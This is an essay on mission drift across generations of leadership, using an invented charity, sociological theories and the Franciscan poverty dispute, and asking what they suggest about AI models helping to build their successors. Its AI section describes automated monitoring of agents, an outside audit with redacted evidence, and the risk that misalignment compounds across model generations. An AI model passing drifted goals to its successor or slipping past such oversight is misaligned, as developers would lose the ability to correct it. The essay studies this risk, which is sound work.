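# Mission drift across generations of leadership, and what it suggests about AI succession

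## What mission drift is and why it is compared with AI succession

Mission drift is a lasting change in what an organization pursues, away from its founders' purpose and without their authorization. Religious orders, charitable foundations, family firms and public companies all eventually pass to leaders who never met the founder. Some of those leaders keep the purpose, some reinterpret it, and some abandon it. Writers on artificial intelligence are interested in this history because AI companies now use each generation of their models to help build the next. If human institutions often lose their purpose as leaders change, a series of AI systems might similarly lose the goals its first designers intended. Whether the history supports that inference depends a good deal on what counts as drift and on the part AI systems actually play in building their successors.

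### Drift, adaptation, failure and survival

An invented charity helps separate these. In 1925 Ada Marsh, a retired schoolteacher in a port town, puts her savings into the Marsh Fund. She writes in its deed that the fund is to give free evening reading lessons to the harbour's working men. She runs it for fifteen years, until her death.

Her successors swap slates for paper, and later move the lessons from Tuesday to Saturday because the dock shifts have changed. These are adaptations, changes of methods or rules that still serve the founder's purpose. When the roof leaks, a treasurer pays for the repairs by charging a few merchants to prepare their children for school entrance examinations. The next treasurer hires a second examination tutor. After forty years, the fund has drifted. It coaches the children of comfortable families and teaches nobody at the harbour to read, although no meeting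 ever voted to abandon the dockers.

The definition covers only changes that are *lasting* and that the founder did not *authorize*. One winter in which paying pupils crowd out the dockers does not count if the trustees put it right in spring. If Marsh had rewritten the deed herself, the change would not count either, because the new purpose would be hers. The case is harder if she gave the trustees the power to amend the purpose as they think fit. She authorized them to amend it, but whether she authorized the result is debatable.

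Mission drift is different from failure. If the fund still invites dockers but its teachers are so bad that nobody learns, it has kept its purpose but isn't achieving it. Survival doesn't show that a fund has avoided drift. The examination-coaching fund may celebrate its centenary in the same building and under the same name, while a fund that taught every docker to read and closed in 1960 would have been faithful to its purpose until the end. Age is a poor measure of fidelity, though it is tempting to use because it is easy to count.

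Practitioners often use the term more narrowly. A writer in Faith & Leadership, an online magazine for leaders of Christian institutions, uses it for cases where an organization's work separates from its identity, and distinguishes this from losing or giving up a mission. The writer cites Peter Greer and Chris Horst, who in their book on the subject describe drift as slow and call it "the natural course for organizations". The wider definition is more useful for historical comparison because outsiders, sometimes looking back centuries later, often cannot tell whether trustees gradually moved away from a purpose or quietly decided to drop it.

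One cause of drift in that essay is success, which opens new opportunities. Catholic universities in the United States built professional schools for immigrants in the early twentieth century, and many later found that professional training had displaced their Catholic identity. Another cause is money. Christian hospitals founded to care for the poor turned towards services that state and federal programmes would pay for, and many became indistinguishable from secular hospitals. The essay gives no counts, so its examples show that drift can happen in these ways but not how common it is. The essay also warns against the opposite error, in which an organization that has already strayed overreacts and clings to a narrow, defensive version of its past. The Marsh Fund would make this mistake if it insisted on slates in 2026.

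### Yardsticks of fidelity

To call a change drift, someone has to compare it with the founder's purpose. They can establish that purpose in at least three ways: by going by the founder's words, by asking what she would probably have judged right in conditions she never saw, or by looking at the organization's early practice, when she was still there to correct it.

Suppose that by 2020 the docks have closed and nearly everyone in the district can read. The newcomers clean offices and drive vans. They read well enough but cannot cope with official forms on a screen. In her surviving letters, Marsh is angry that employers cheated dockers with contracts the men could not read. Her attendance book lists women from the first winter, all her teachers were unpaid neighbours, and she once refused a grant from the town council.

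A trustee now proposes that paid staff, on a council grant, teach men and women to complete online forms. This is drift if judged by Marsh's words, since it is neither a reading lesson nor confined to the working men of the harbour. It looks like adaptation if judged by what she would probably have thought, because it protects people from documents that could ruin them. The proposal matches early practice in including women, who were welcome from the start, but departs from it in paying staff and taking council money. A second trustee wants to keep the old class, for working men only, with its three remaining pupils. That plan follows the deed exactly, but it fits badly with the attendance book and probably with what Marsh cared about.

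None of these yardsticks is reliable alone. Anyone can check a proposal against the founder's words, but she chose them for the town she knew. Trustees can apply her probable judgment to conditions she never faced, but for that reason nobody can verify it, and a trustee who wants the council grant will tend to conclude that Marsh would have wanted it too. Early practice is evidence of what she tolerated as well as what she wrote, but it reflects circumstance as well as purpose. She may have refused the grant on principle, or because a shipowner ran the council that year. A claim that most organizations drift, or that few do, therefore means little unless the person making it names the yardstick.

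### Means of preservation

Founders have relied on four main devices to keep successors to a purpose.

- **Founding texts.** A founding text is a document in which founders state their purpose for successors: a monastic rule, a will, a trust deed, a family firm's house code. AI developers have begun to write constitutions for their models, which belong here too.
- **Charters.** A charter is a founding text with legal force, which a court or regulator can enforce. Marsh's deed is a charter if the law recognizes her fund as a charitable trust; her letters about cheated dockers are not.
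- **Selection of successors.** Marsh might choose the first trustees herself and require that two of every five be former pupils.
- **Outside inspection.** She might also invite a teachers' association to visit each year, talk to the pupils and publish what it finds.

Each of these safeguards has an obvious weakness. A text depends on how its readers interpret it. A charter can be enforced only if someone has the legal right, the money and the will to go to court. Trustees who choose their own replacements may choose people like themselves, and so pass a small misunderstanding on to the next cohort. Inspectors see only what their hosts allow them to see.

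The devices also work at different times. A careful appointment takes effect at the handoff, when control passes from one leader to the next. A lawsuit or an inspector's visit can still act decades later as a restoring force, a process that detects departure from the founding purpose and pushes the organization back towards it. Without a restoring force, even small errors at each handoff can add up.

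### AI succession

AI succession is a series of AI generations in which each helps to design, train, test or align the next. Aligning a system means making it pursue the goals its developers intend. Building a new model takes engineering (writing the code, running the computers, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run and interpreting the results). A few years ago people did practically all of this work, but the current model now does much of the work on its replacement.

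The most detailed figures are self-reported by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark state that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. They caution that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. The figure also does not measure Claude's share of the decisions. They write that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its ability to choose what to aim at.

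One of their tests bears on that gap. They picked 129 moments at which an Anthropic researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the suggestion of the best model of April 2026 to the human's choice 64% of the time. This selection favored the models, because the human choices left room for improvement. On another 127 moments, where the human's choice was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

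Another experiment comes closer to succession. Anthropic had Claude agents work on an open problem in alignment, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The weaker model is roughly in the position of an older generation that helps to train a newer one. Results were scored by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

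Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave broader figures in September 2026. The company rated its research and development work on a scale devised by the research organization Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" refers to level AL4, where the model completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least does large pieces under close human direction. Anthropic added that Claude was not operating fully autonomously on any measured subset of the work.

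The index is a rough measure. Anthropic built it from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, so it can only cover work that left a written record. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries its own risk.

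Checking is now automated as well as building. Raj cites Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents working at any given time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor screens every action before the agent takes it. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of these reach a person.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, provided an outside check of a sort on 5 November with its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers spent eleven weeks on the inquiry. They estimated, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They attributed most of the acceleration to AI and found that human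 researchers still controlled the process. They also listed three unreleased models whose training runs ended between July and October 2026, a month or two apart. A foundation, by comparison, might change its president once in a decade.

This outside inspection has a familiar weakness. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company removed a majority of the evidence its researchers had found most informative, so outsiders can check the conclusions only in part. The headline estimate also concerns speed, so it does not show whether a model's goals pass intact to its successor.

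For now, people at Anthropic decide what the next model should be, and Claude is closer to the staff who train and examine an heir than to an abbot who names one. That may change. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, put the chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), though this is one man's forecast and his company has a stake in the matter. AI developers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for the full version, in which a system designs and develops its own successor autonomously. Favaro and Clark are least certain about alignment in that case. They write in Anthropic's June essay that today's rare misalignments "could compound as the models build their successors". They also allow that models might be aligned well enough to find solutions people have missed, or wise enough to stop.

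### The argument from precedent

The fear of compounding misalignment is close to the fear of a founder writing a deed. The argument from precedent makes the connection explicit:

1. Organizations hand their purposes on through successors who understand or share those purposes imperfectly.
2. From the historical record one can learn how often purposes change without the founders' authority, and why.
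3. Handoffs between AI generations resemble handoffs between human leaders in the respects that cause such change.

If all this holds, developers should expect drift across AI generations unless they have stronger ways to preserve a mission than religious orders, foundations and firms had. They could also learn from those institutions which methods are worth copying.

The claim about imperfect successors (premise 1) is the least controversial. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that information becomes corrupted as people pass it from generation to generation, and that writing reduces this corruption without eliminating it. They add that a human delegate nearly always has other desires, such as survival or status, besides the goal of whoever delegated the task. Sociological theories of what follows a founder's death also bear on this premise, because they offer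 reasons why a successor cannot simply take the founder's place. Surveys of how boards and executives choose successors are relevant too.

The historical claim (premise 2) concerns both why purposes change and how often they do, and these questions need different evidence. Case histories and legal records can help explain why, because they show who wanted what in a dispute. They are poor evidence of how often purposes change, since historians write about institutions that lasted or had dramatic disputes. Estimating frequency requires statistics on many organizations, including those that disappeared, to avoid survivorship bias, the error of judging only from the organizations that lasted. Laboratory experiments in which researchers replace the members of a small group one at a time can also help explain why purposes change. They isolate turnover from everything else that happens to a real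 institution over a century, but the stakes are far lower.

Frequent handoffs matter because each one adds to the risk of drift. If each handoff has an independent 5% chance of causing a lasting change of purpose, the original purpose has about a 60% chance of surviving ten handoffs (0.95^10) and about a 13% chance of surviving forty. Both assumptions are questionable. A careless appointment may make the next one worse, and organizations sometimes return to a purpose they had left, which this calculation rules out.

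The argument depends mostly on the claim that AI succession resembles succession among human leaders (premise 3), which research on monks or foundation trustees cannot establish. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that advanced AI could preserve values almost indefinitely. Direct evidence has to come from experiments in which one AI model trains or instructs another and researchers measure what the second one picks up.

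## Theories of what happens when a founder is gone

Sociologists have argued for more than a century about why organizations change after a founder dies, and whether the death has much to do with it. Most either build on or argue against the work of Max Weber, a German sociologist who died in 1920. Weber's account of why people obey explains why a successor cannot simply inherit the obedience people gave the founder.

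### Weber on charisma and succession

Weber, in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, distinguished three pure types of legitimate authority, which real organizations usually mix. Under *legal* authority, people obey impersonal rules, and officials may give orders only within the powers those rules assign to their office. Under *traditional* authority, they are loyal to a chief whose powers and limits come from custom. Under *charismatic* authority, they obey an individual, such as a prophet or a war hero, because they believe he has exceptional gifts. The gifts need not be real. Weber counted Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, among his examples while allowing that Smith might have been a sophisticated swindler.

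Weber thought that charismatic authority "cannot remain stable". It depends on followers' belief, so a leader who fails for long enough loses it, and it belongs to one person, who will die. The leader's circle also has no regular income. Its members live on gifts or booty, without salaries, fixed posts or rules of promotion. A few enthusiasts can live that way, but most followers eventually need to earn a living from the cause.

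Weber called the change from a founder's personal authority to authority based on tradition, office or rules the "routinization of charisma". Disciples and staff drive it. Ordinary followers want the community to continue, but the staff want it more, because their standing depends on it and they would like to have families and a secure place in society. So they turn informal missions into posts with incomes, and set training and tests for newcomers. A charismatic founder can ignore these tests, but Weber thought a successor could not, at least if the staff chose him.

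These interests come into the open when the leader disappears and someone has to replace him. Weber listed six ways of doing it.

| Way of finding a successor | Example | What the heir's claim rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Monks look for a child with the signs of a reincarnated Dalai Lama | The signs, around which a tradition grows |
| Revelation | An oracle is said to have picked Saul as king of Israel | Trust in the technique |
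| Designation by the leader | Roman magistrates originally named their successors | The act of naming |
| Designation by the staff | Clergy chose a bishop and the lay community recognized him | The correctness of the choice, later of the procedure |
| Heredity | Gurus and village priests in India inherited their positions | Descent |
| Office | A bishop ordains a priest by the laying on of hands | The rite and the office |

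Not every movement can use every method of succession. Talcott Parsons, in his introduction to *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, points out that the Catholic Church could attach charisma to an office only because it understood grace as separable from particular people and families. The priest's own character then matters much less. As Swatos puts it in *Routinization*, the office confers sanctity on the occupant's acts whatever his morals.

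Weber described a change in why people obey, which may or may not bring mission drift. His account includes pressures both toward drift and against it, and he did not say which is usually stronger. Staff who live off the cause have a reason to prefer whichever version of it pays. But a disciple is loyal to a person, who may announce new obligations tomorrow, while the modern official in Weber's *Economy and Society* (1978) owes loyalty to the purpose of his office. A routinized organization could therefore hold to a purpose more steadily than its founder did.

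### Causes other than the founder's death

Robert Michels, a younger associate of Weber's, thought that organizations abandon their aims even while their founders are alive. His *Political Parties* (1911) is largely about the German Social Democratic Party, which preached revolution and had built up a large paid staff, a press and substantial funds. Michels argued that a mass party needs full-time officials, who acquire skills that ordinary members lack and control the newspapers and the money. Few of these officials could easily return to manual work, so preserving the party replaces the original cause as their main aim, and they avoid anything that might get the party banned, including revolution.

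Michels differs from Weber mainly on timing. Weber also expected staff interests to operate before and after a succession, but he thought the succession itself was crucial. If Michels is right, drift should follow the growth of a paid staff, and replacing the leader should make little difference. His own case supports him, since August Bebel, who helped found the party's forerunner in 1869, was still a chairman when the book appeared. But one party, described by a disillusioned former member, is weak evidence for what Michels called an iron law.

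In "Bureaucratic Structure and Personality" (1940), Robert Merton argued that rules can defeat their own purpose even when an organization's leaders are not self-interested. An organization that wants reliable conduct, he argued, trains its staff to follow rules and promotes those who do. The staff become attached to the rules themselves and keep applying them where they defeat their purpose. His example was Bernt Balchen, the pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. American officials held that Balchen had not met the residence requirement for citizenship, because he had left the country to serve on Byrd's American expedition.

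Weber regarded a disciplined bureaucracy as technically superior to any other form of administration. Merton's argument implies that such a bureaucracy will serve its purpose worst when conditions change, and that its most conscientious officials will do much of the damage. This drift is hard to detect from records, because officials may be following the founder's words perfectly.

Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) examines how local groups influenced the Tennessee Valley Authority, which Congress created in 1933 to develop a poor river basin with dams, cheap electricity and better farming. The new agency needed local support, so it handed much of its farm program to the region's agricultural colleges. The colleges' extension services had close ties to the Farm Bureau, an organization that mainly represented better-off farmers. Selznick used the term co-optation for this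 practice of taking outsiders into an organization's decision-making to ward off a threat from them. The colleges and their allies defended the agency, and in return they gained influence over its policy. The TVA sided against other federal agencies that were trying to help poor tenant farmers, and it retreated from a plan to keep wide strips of reservoir shoreline publicly owned.

Selznick would therefore predict the direction of drift by asking whose support an organization cannot do without. Two agencies with the same founding text, kind of staff and sequence of leaders should drift in different directions if they depend on different local interests. Weber's account of succession gives no reason to expect this.

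The polio charity that David Sills studied in *The Volunteers* (1957) comes close to a natural test of whether organizations change purpose because they lose their founder or because they achieve their goal. Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938, and it kept fighting polio after he died in 1945. In 1955 researchers announced that Jonas Salk's vaccine worked, which left the foundation with many volunteers, a fundraising campaign called the March of Dimes, and less polio to fight. It turned to birth defects in 1958. Sills, writing before that decision, had argued that the foundation was well placed to find a new goal. On his account, success prompts a change of purpose, so the change should come after the goal is met, however long the founder has been dead.

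Basil O'Connor, Roosevelt's former law partner, ran the foundation from the start and was still running it in 1958, when it adopted the new goal. If he counts as a founder, Roosevelt's death was not a full handoff, and the new goal was not drift, because a founder authorized it.

Arthur Stinchcombe's essay "Social Structure and Organizations" (1965), by contrast, argues that organizations take their form from the labor, technology and law available when they begin, and then keep it. For example, industries that took shape before the factory age still used more unpaid family labor in the twentieth century than industries that arose later. If he is right, an organization's founding date should predict its structure better than the number of leaders it has had since. His claim is about structure, however, and an organization can keep its structure while its purpose changes.

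These accounts can all be true at once, so they are hard to test on a single history. The Marsh Fund drifted after merchants began paying its bills (Selznick), after it hired examination tutors who had wages to protect (Michels), and after its founder died (Weber). A historian with only the fund's minute books could defend any of the three accounts.

### Routinization that kept the mission

Harrison Trice and Janice Beyer took up what Weber had left open, the conditions under which a founder's message survives routinization. In 1986 they compared two American movements, Alcoholics Anonymous and the National Council on Alcoholism, and concluded that the first had routinized its founder's charisma much more successfully. They identified five elements of routinization:

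- an administration, separate from the founder, that carries out the program;
- rites and ceremonies that pass some of the founder's charisma to other members;
- written and oral traditions that contain the founder's message;
- a successor who resembles the founder and is committed to the mission;
- members who continue to identify with the original mission.

If the last item, continued attachment to the mission, counts as part of routinization, then the claim that full routinization preserves the mission is partly true by definition. The other four items are more useful because an observer can check for them before knowing the outcome.

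Beyer later applied the scheme to SEMATECH, a consortium that American chipmakers formed in 1987, with federal money, to recover ground lost to Japanese competitors. Its first chief executive, Intel co-founder Robert Noyce, died in 1990 after about two years in the post. In *Transforming an industry in crisis*, Beyer and Browning (1999) drew on two sets of interviews with people at various levels, archives and direct observation. They found that Noyce's vision persisted after his death through forms of routinization already in place, and that the industry's other leaders had deliberately acted to support his charisma. Many of those leaders could cooperate because they shared a history in the early semiconductor business.

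Noyce was still there to object while his colleagues turned his ideas into routines. When staff do this only after a founder dies, they also decide what the founder's ideas were.

How well SEMATECH kept to its mission depends on the measure used. *Terminating Institutionalized Termination* (2011), a case study covering 1980 to 1995, treats SEMATECH as a temporary project that turned into a permanent organization. In the late 1990s the consortium opened its work to foreign chipmakers, although it had been set up to rescue American firms from foreign competition. This went well beyond the 1987 plan, though it could be called adaptation, since the American industry had recovered by then.

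A doctoral dissertation, *How is charisma routinized?*, used a computer simulation of Trice and Beyer's theory to examine how much of each element is needed for routinization. Its data came from the SEMATECH study, so it does not add a second case.

### New religions after their prophets

J. Gordon Melton, a historian of American religion, wrote the introduction to Miller (1991), *When prophets die*, a collection of case studies. *The Survival of New Religious Movements*, a review of the book, reports his view that the end of a new religion usually has "nothing to do with the demise of the founder", even though so many religious movements depend on one dominant personality and so ought to be the most vulnerable to a founder's death. In his account, they usually end because the public did not respond or the founder was bad at organizing. Most of the groups that die do so in their first decade.

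The case studies mostly support him. The chapter on the Unification Church doesn't test his claim, because the church's founder was still alive. Of the other groups, only the Spirit Fruit Society, a small communal group, fell apart after its founder's death. But survival is an undemanding standard, since it counts both the Latter-day Saints, who had more than 7.7 million members by the review's figures, and the Shakers, who had seven. Miller did not claim that his selection was comprehensive, and any such collection risks survivorship bias. Melton, who compiled an encyclopedia of American religions, knew of far more groups than these, but the dozen chapters cannot by themselves establish what "usually" happens.

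His remark about the first decade is consistent with another idea in Stinchcombe's essay, the "liability of newness", which is the tendency of young organizations to fail more often than old ones. A prophet who dies after twenty years leaves a group that is already past its most dangerous period. Comparisons of failures before and after founders' deaths therefore have to account for the group's age, or the deaths will look less harmful than they are.

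Melton's objection refutes the popular belief that a movement collapses when its leader dies, but it is much weaker against Weber, who never said that it must. Weber claimed that charismatic *authority* cannot last in its original form, and that a group that survives will have replaced it with something else. The staff's strong interest in keeping the group going is even a reason to expect survival. Melton does show that succession may be less dangerous than Weber's emphasis on it suggests. Only a movement that outlived its founder and never routinized would contradict Weber's main claim.

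Andrews-Lee (2021), in *The Emergence and Revival of Charismatic Movements*, argues that at least two movements stayed charismatic after their founders were gone, those of Juan Perón in Argentina and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela. In both, she found, supporters kept a deep emotional attachment to the founder, party institutions stayed weak, and later leaders ruled by personal appeal. The movements came back to power in bursts. Successors whom the founder chose to take over immediately faced severe obstacles. The most successful leaders usually put themselves forward years later, during a crisis, and imitated the founder's style. This could be seen as a version of Weber's first method, the search for a new charismatic leader, but Weber expected such a search to become a tradition with fixed criteria, and in Argentina that had not happened after seventy years.

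Her evidence is also relevant to mission drift. Peronist leaders have reversed policy, ranging from left to right, while claiming the same founder. Followers can remain devoted to a founder through large changes in what the movement does, so their devotion is poor evidence that his purpose has survived.

### Mechanisms without rates

Some of these writers say the changes they describe must happen. Michels proposed an iron law, and Petit (2012), in *Like a phoenix from the ashes*, calls the routinization of charisma inevitable in the long term. Petit illustrates this with the thirty-year career of one European chief executive, but a single career can only show what routinization looks like, not that it always happens.

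Later research has done little to fill the gap. The dissertation on routinization quotes the leadership scholars Jay Conger and Rabindra Kanungo, who wrote in 1998 that "we know almost nothing" about the subject. In *Revisiting Weber's charismatic leadership*, Milosevic and Bass (2014) found that studies of charismatic leaders still paid almost no attention to time, and that few had looked systematically at how charisma is lost.

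None of the theories predicts how likely a handoff is to change an organization's purpose. The mechanisms described here could all be real whether the chance is 1% or 30%. Estimating it requires counting cases, as in a study of magazines that lost their founders. The theories also don't establish which mechanism matters most in a given organization, which requires detailed histories like those of Disney and Hewlett-Packard.

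## The Franciscan dispute over poverty

Francis of Assisi, an Italian merchant's son who died in 1226, founded the Order of Friars Minor, or Franciscans. He wanted the friars to imitate Christ by owning nothing and to live by manual work and begging. For a hundred years after his death, they argued about what this required. Historians can follow the argument closely because both sides appealed to Francis's writings and a series of popes answered in formal letters called bulls. These sometimes repeat an earlier pope's wording with small changes.

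### What Francis wrote

In *The Rule of the Franciscan Order* (1223), Francis forbade the friars to receive money, directly or through an intermediary. Their superiors could rely on "spiritual friends" outside the order to clothe the friars and provide for the sick, as long as no friar received money. Friars who worked could accept necessities as pay for themselves and their brothers. Friars were to appropriate "neither house, nor place, nor anything". Pope Honorius III confirmed the Rule that November, which made it a charter under church law.

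Shortly before he died, Francis of Assisi dictated a second text, *The Testament of St Francis* (1226), which no pope confirmed. In it he recalled the first brothers, who had given everything to the poor and were content with one patched tunic. He told the friars to refuse churches and houses that did not suit the poverty they had promised, and not to ask the papal court for letters to obtain a church, protect their preaching or escape persecution. He forbade them to add any gloss, or interpretive comment, to the Rule or the Testament, and ordered their superiors to read the two texts together at every chapter, the order's governing assembly.

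Francis tried hard to control how later readers treated his words, but his authority to give these orders was weak. He had resigned as head of the order in 1220, and in the Testament he promised to obey the minister general, who now led it, as his master. A few lines later he commanded the same minister to add nothing to his words and take nothing away. He also insisted that the Testament was not another rule, although its ban on papal letters was new.

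### Growth before and after the founder's death

The order grew from twelve members to about 3,000 by 1221, according to a chronicler cited in *History of the Franciscan Movement* (Muscat, 2008). Jacques de Vitry, a bishop who admired the friars, warned in 1220 that they were sending untested young men across the world, and that September Pope Honorius III required a year's probation for newcomers. Honorius also wrote letters vouching for the friars to suspicious bishops, and in 1224, at the friars' request, he allowed them to celebrate Mass in their own chapels. The friars were already obtaining the kind of letter that Francis would forbid in 1226.

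This timing fits Michels's argument that growth changes an organization while its founder is still alive. Until his death, Francis resisted the friars who wanted papal privileges, according to the historian Felice Accrocca, whose article Devery summarizes in *A detailed summary of Quo elongati*. Francis's death removed the strongest opponent of changes that were already under way.

The papacy used the friars as preachers in fast-growing cities, theologians in the new universities, and inquisitors in the campaign against heresy. This work required books, churches and permanent houses, and the houses needed repairs. When Agnellus, the first head of the English province, looked through the London friars' accounts and found that they had spent too much even on a modest life, he threw the registers on the floor and slapped his own face.

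Gifts added to the difficulty. In 1228 Pope Gregory IX asked all Christians to give money for a great basilica at Assisi in Francis's honour, and promised an indulgence (a remission of penance) in return. Brother Elias, a companion of Francis, is said to have raised collections for it throughout the order. Selznick asked whose support an organization cannot do without. For the friars, it was fairly clearly that of the papacy, which protected them against hostile bishops, and of townspeople, on whom they depended for almost everything else.

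### The first interpretation

The general chapter of 1230 argued fiercely over the Rule. The minister general, Giovanni Parenti, reportedly carried a copy and insisted that everyone could keep it to the letter. He still led the delegation that asked the pope to interpret it.

The friars took the question to Pope Gregory IX, who had known Francis well. As Cardinal Hugolino of Ostia, Gregory had been the order's protector, a post Francis had provided for in the Rule. In *Quo elongati* (1230), he held that the Testament did not bind the friars, for two reasons. Francis could not impose an obligation that concerned everyone without the consent of the brothers, especially the ministers. He also could not bind his successors, because one equal has no authority over another.

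That ruling also removed the ban on glosses, which appeared only in the Testament. Gregory could now interpret the Rule, and he claimed that his long friendship with Francis qualified him to do so. He wrote that he had been at Francis's side while Francis composed the Rule, and so knew his intentions more fully than others did. He was setting aside Francis's explicit instructions by appealing to what Francis would have judged right.

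Historians disagree about Gregory's sincerity. Edith Pásztor regards the argument as a skilful way around Francis's prohibitions. Accrocca, in Devery's summary, replies that Gregory did not need such a tactic, because he could have invoked the promise of obedience to the papacy that Francis made in the Rule. Both points have some force. Gregory probably knew Francis's mind better than most people, but he was also in conflict with Emperor Frederick II and needed the friars' help.

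His solution to the ban on money was to treat the man who handled it as someone else's agent. Suppose a friary needed cloth and a townsman offered to pay. The friars could not take his money, but they could present an agent who would pay the weaver. Legally, the agent acted for the donor or the seller, even if the friars had chosen him, so no friar had received money through an intermediary. The agent had to pay promptly and keep nothing back. For other pressing needs, he could deposit the money with a spiritual friend of the order.

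Gregory treated property in a similar way. The friars could own nothing, individually or in common, but they could use books, tools and other movable goods that the Rule allowed. Houses continued to belong to whoever had owned them. This was stricter than the position of some friars, who had begun to claim that movable goods belonged to the order as a body.

Gregory also refused the friars' requests to let the minister general delegate the examination of preachers and to let the deputies of absent provincial ministers admit new members, citing the Rule both times. By 1241 he had allowed provincial ministers to license preachers and to delegate admissions, so even where he had upheld the Rule's text, his rulings lasted only about ten years.

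### From necessity to convenience

Elias became minister general in 1232 and governed much as Francis had, resisting written constitutions. In 1239 ministers from north of the Alps deposed him with Gregory's support. The chronicler Salimbene, who disliked Elias, complained that he had given offices to lay brothers, who were not clergy. According to Devery's *A detailed summary of Ordinem vestrum*, another digest of Accrocca's work, the new leaders wrote many constitutions and tried to limit the entry of laymen. They preferred recruits who had taught law, medicine or the arts, or who were famous preachers. Francis had told illiterate friars not to worry about learning. Educated clerics were now choosing more educated clerics, although they also set punishments for friars who put up oversized or over-decorated buildings.

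Innocent IV issued the second major interpretation, *Ordinem vestrum*, in 1245. He reused much of Gregory's wording, so the changes are easy to see.

| Subject | Francis's Rule, 1223 | Gregory IX, 1230 | Innocent IV, 1245 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What money may buy | Friars may not receive money at all | Necessities, through an agent | Necessary or useful things, through an agent |
| Money left over | No provision | The agent pays promptly; a friend may hold money for pressing needs | The agent may keep it for the friars' later needs |
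| Books and tools | Friars may appropriate nothing | Use without ownership | Use without ownership |
| Houses | Friars may appropriate none | The existing owners keep their rights | The Roman Church owns them unless the donor reserves ownership |

Adding "useful" made the limit much looser, because a friar can ask whether he will go hungry without something, but almost anything is useful. Transferring ownership to the Roman Church also removed a practical check. A donor who still owned a friary might object to what the friars did with it, while the pope was far away and wanted them to flourish.

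Many friars thought Innocent had gone too far. At Metz in 1254, the general chapter suspended his ruling wherever it was more permissive than Gregory's. The chronicler Thomas of Eccleston credits a small English-led group with winning the point against almost the whole assembly. The order had corrected some of its drift from within, but it went back only to Gregory's interpretation of 1230, not to the Testament or to the Rule as Francis had wanted friars to read it. Gregory's allowances for agents and for use without ownership, which had been new 24 years earlier, were now the strict position.

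The record of Francis himself was also changing. In 1244 the order asked people who had known him to send their memories. His companions Leo, Rufinus and Angelo replied only in August 1246, and Accrocca thinks Innocent's bull persuaded them that they had to speak. Thomas of Celano, who had written a life of Francis in 1228–29, used their material in a new one in 1247. The new life had a chapter of examples against money, while the first had no stories about money set after the early days of Francis's conversion.

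In the new life, Thomas also had Francis say that friars hold nothing as property, although they cannot live without the use of houses. The historian Raoul Manselli warned against attributing this distinction to Francis, and Accrocca agrees that it probably echoes Gregory's bull. If they are right, a reader in 1250 who checked the pope's interpretation against the words attributed to Francis would have found that those words already included it.

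### How poor a friar had to be

In 1279 Nicholas III tried to settle every remaining doubt about the Rule in *Exiit qui Seminat*. He distinguished a legal right to use a thing from "simple use in fact". A guest who sleeps in a friend's spare bed uses it but has no right to it that he could enforce in court. In Nicholas's view, friars used everything this way. *Pope John XXII and the Franciscan Ideal of Absolute Poverty* (Brunner, 2006) points out that Nicholas defined poverty as a lack of property rights and connected it with the life of Christ and the apostles. Nicholas also told the friars to be moderate in what they used, but did not say whether their vow required it.

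Under this arrangement, a friar could own nothing and still eat well in a comfortable house that belonged to the pope. Peter John Olivi, a friar from southern France, argued that the vow of poverty included *usus pauper*, or restricted use, so a friar who lived richly broke his vow no matter who owned the property.

His opponents had serious objections. Most friars lived somewhere between luxury and destitution, where nobody could say exactly when use became too rich. Breaking a vow was a mortal sin, so a vow without a clear limit put every friar's soul at risk. The Dominicans, the other large order of friars, avoided this danger by vowing obedience according to their rule instead of promising to keep everything in it. The vow also threatened discipline. If the Rule was the Gospel and the Gospel required restricted use, a friar whose superior ordered him to live more comfortably had a duty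 to refuse, and Olivi accepted this conclusion.

After Olivi died in 1298, the order divided more sharply into the Spirituals, who demanded restricted use of goods, and the Community, which included the leadership. Some Spirituals wore distinctive clothes or withdrew to separate houses, and a few defended those houses with weapons. Clement V heard both sides from 1309. In 1312 he upheld many of the Spirituals' complaints about falling standards, although the Community said it already punished such offences. He ruled that the vow covered the specific restrictions in the Rule but not the general duty Olivi had proposed, and he forbade each side to call the other heretical. This compromise might have worked, but Clement and the minister general both died soon afterwards, and for two years nobody held either post.

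### John XXII

John XXII, a lawyer who became pope in 1316, treated the quarrel as a matter of obedience. In October 1317 he ruled that superiors would decide how poor a friar's clothing had to be and whether a friary could store grain and wine. He mocked the Spirituals' short and squalid habits and complained about having to deal with such petty things. Clement had also let superiors decide about storage, but only with the consent of older friars in the house, a condition John did not mention.

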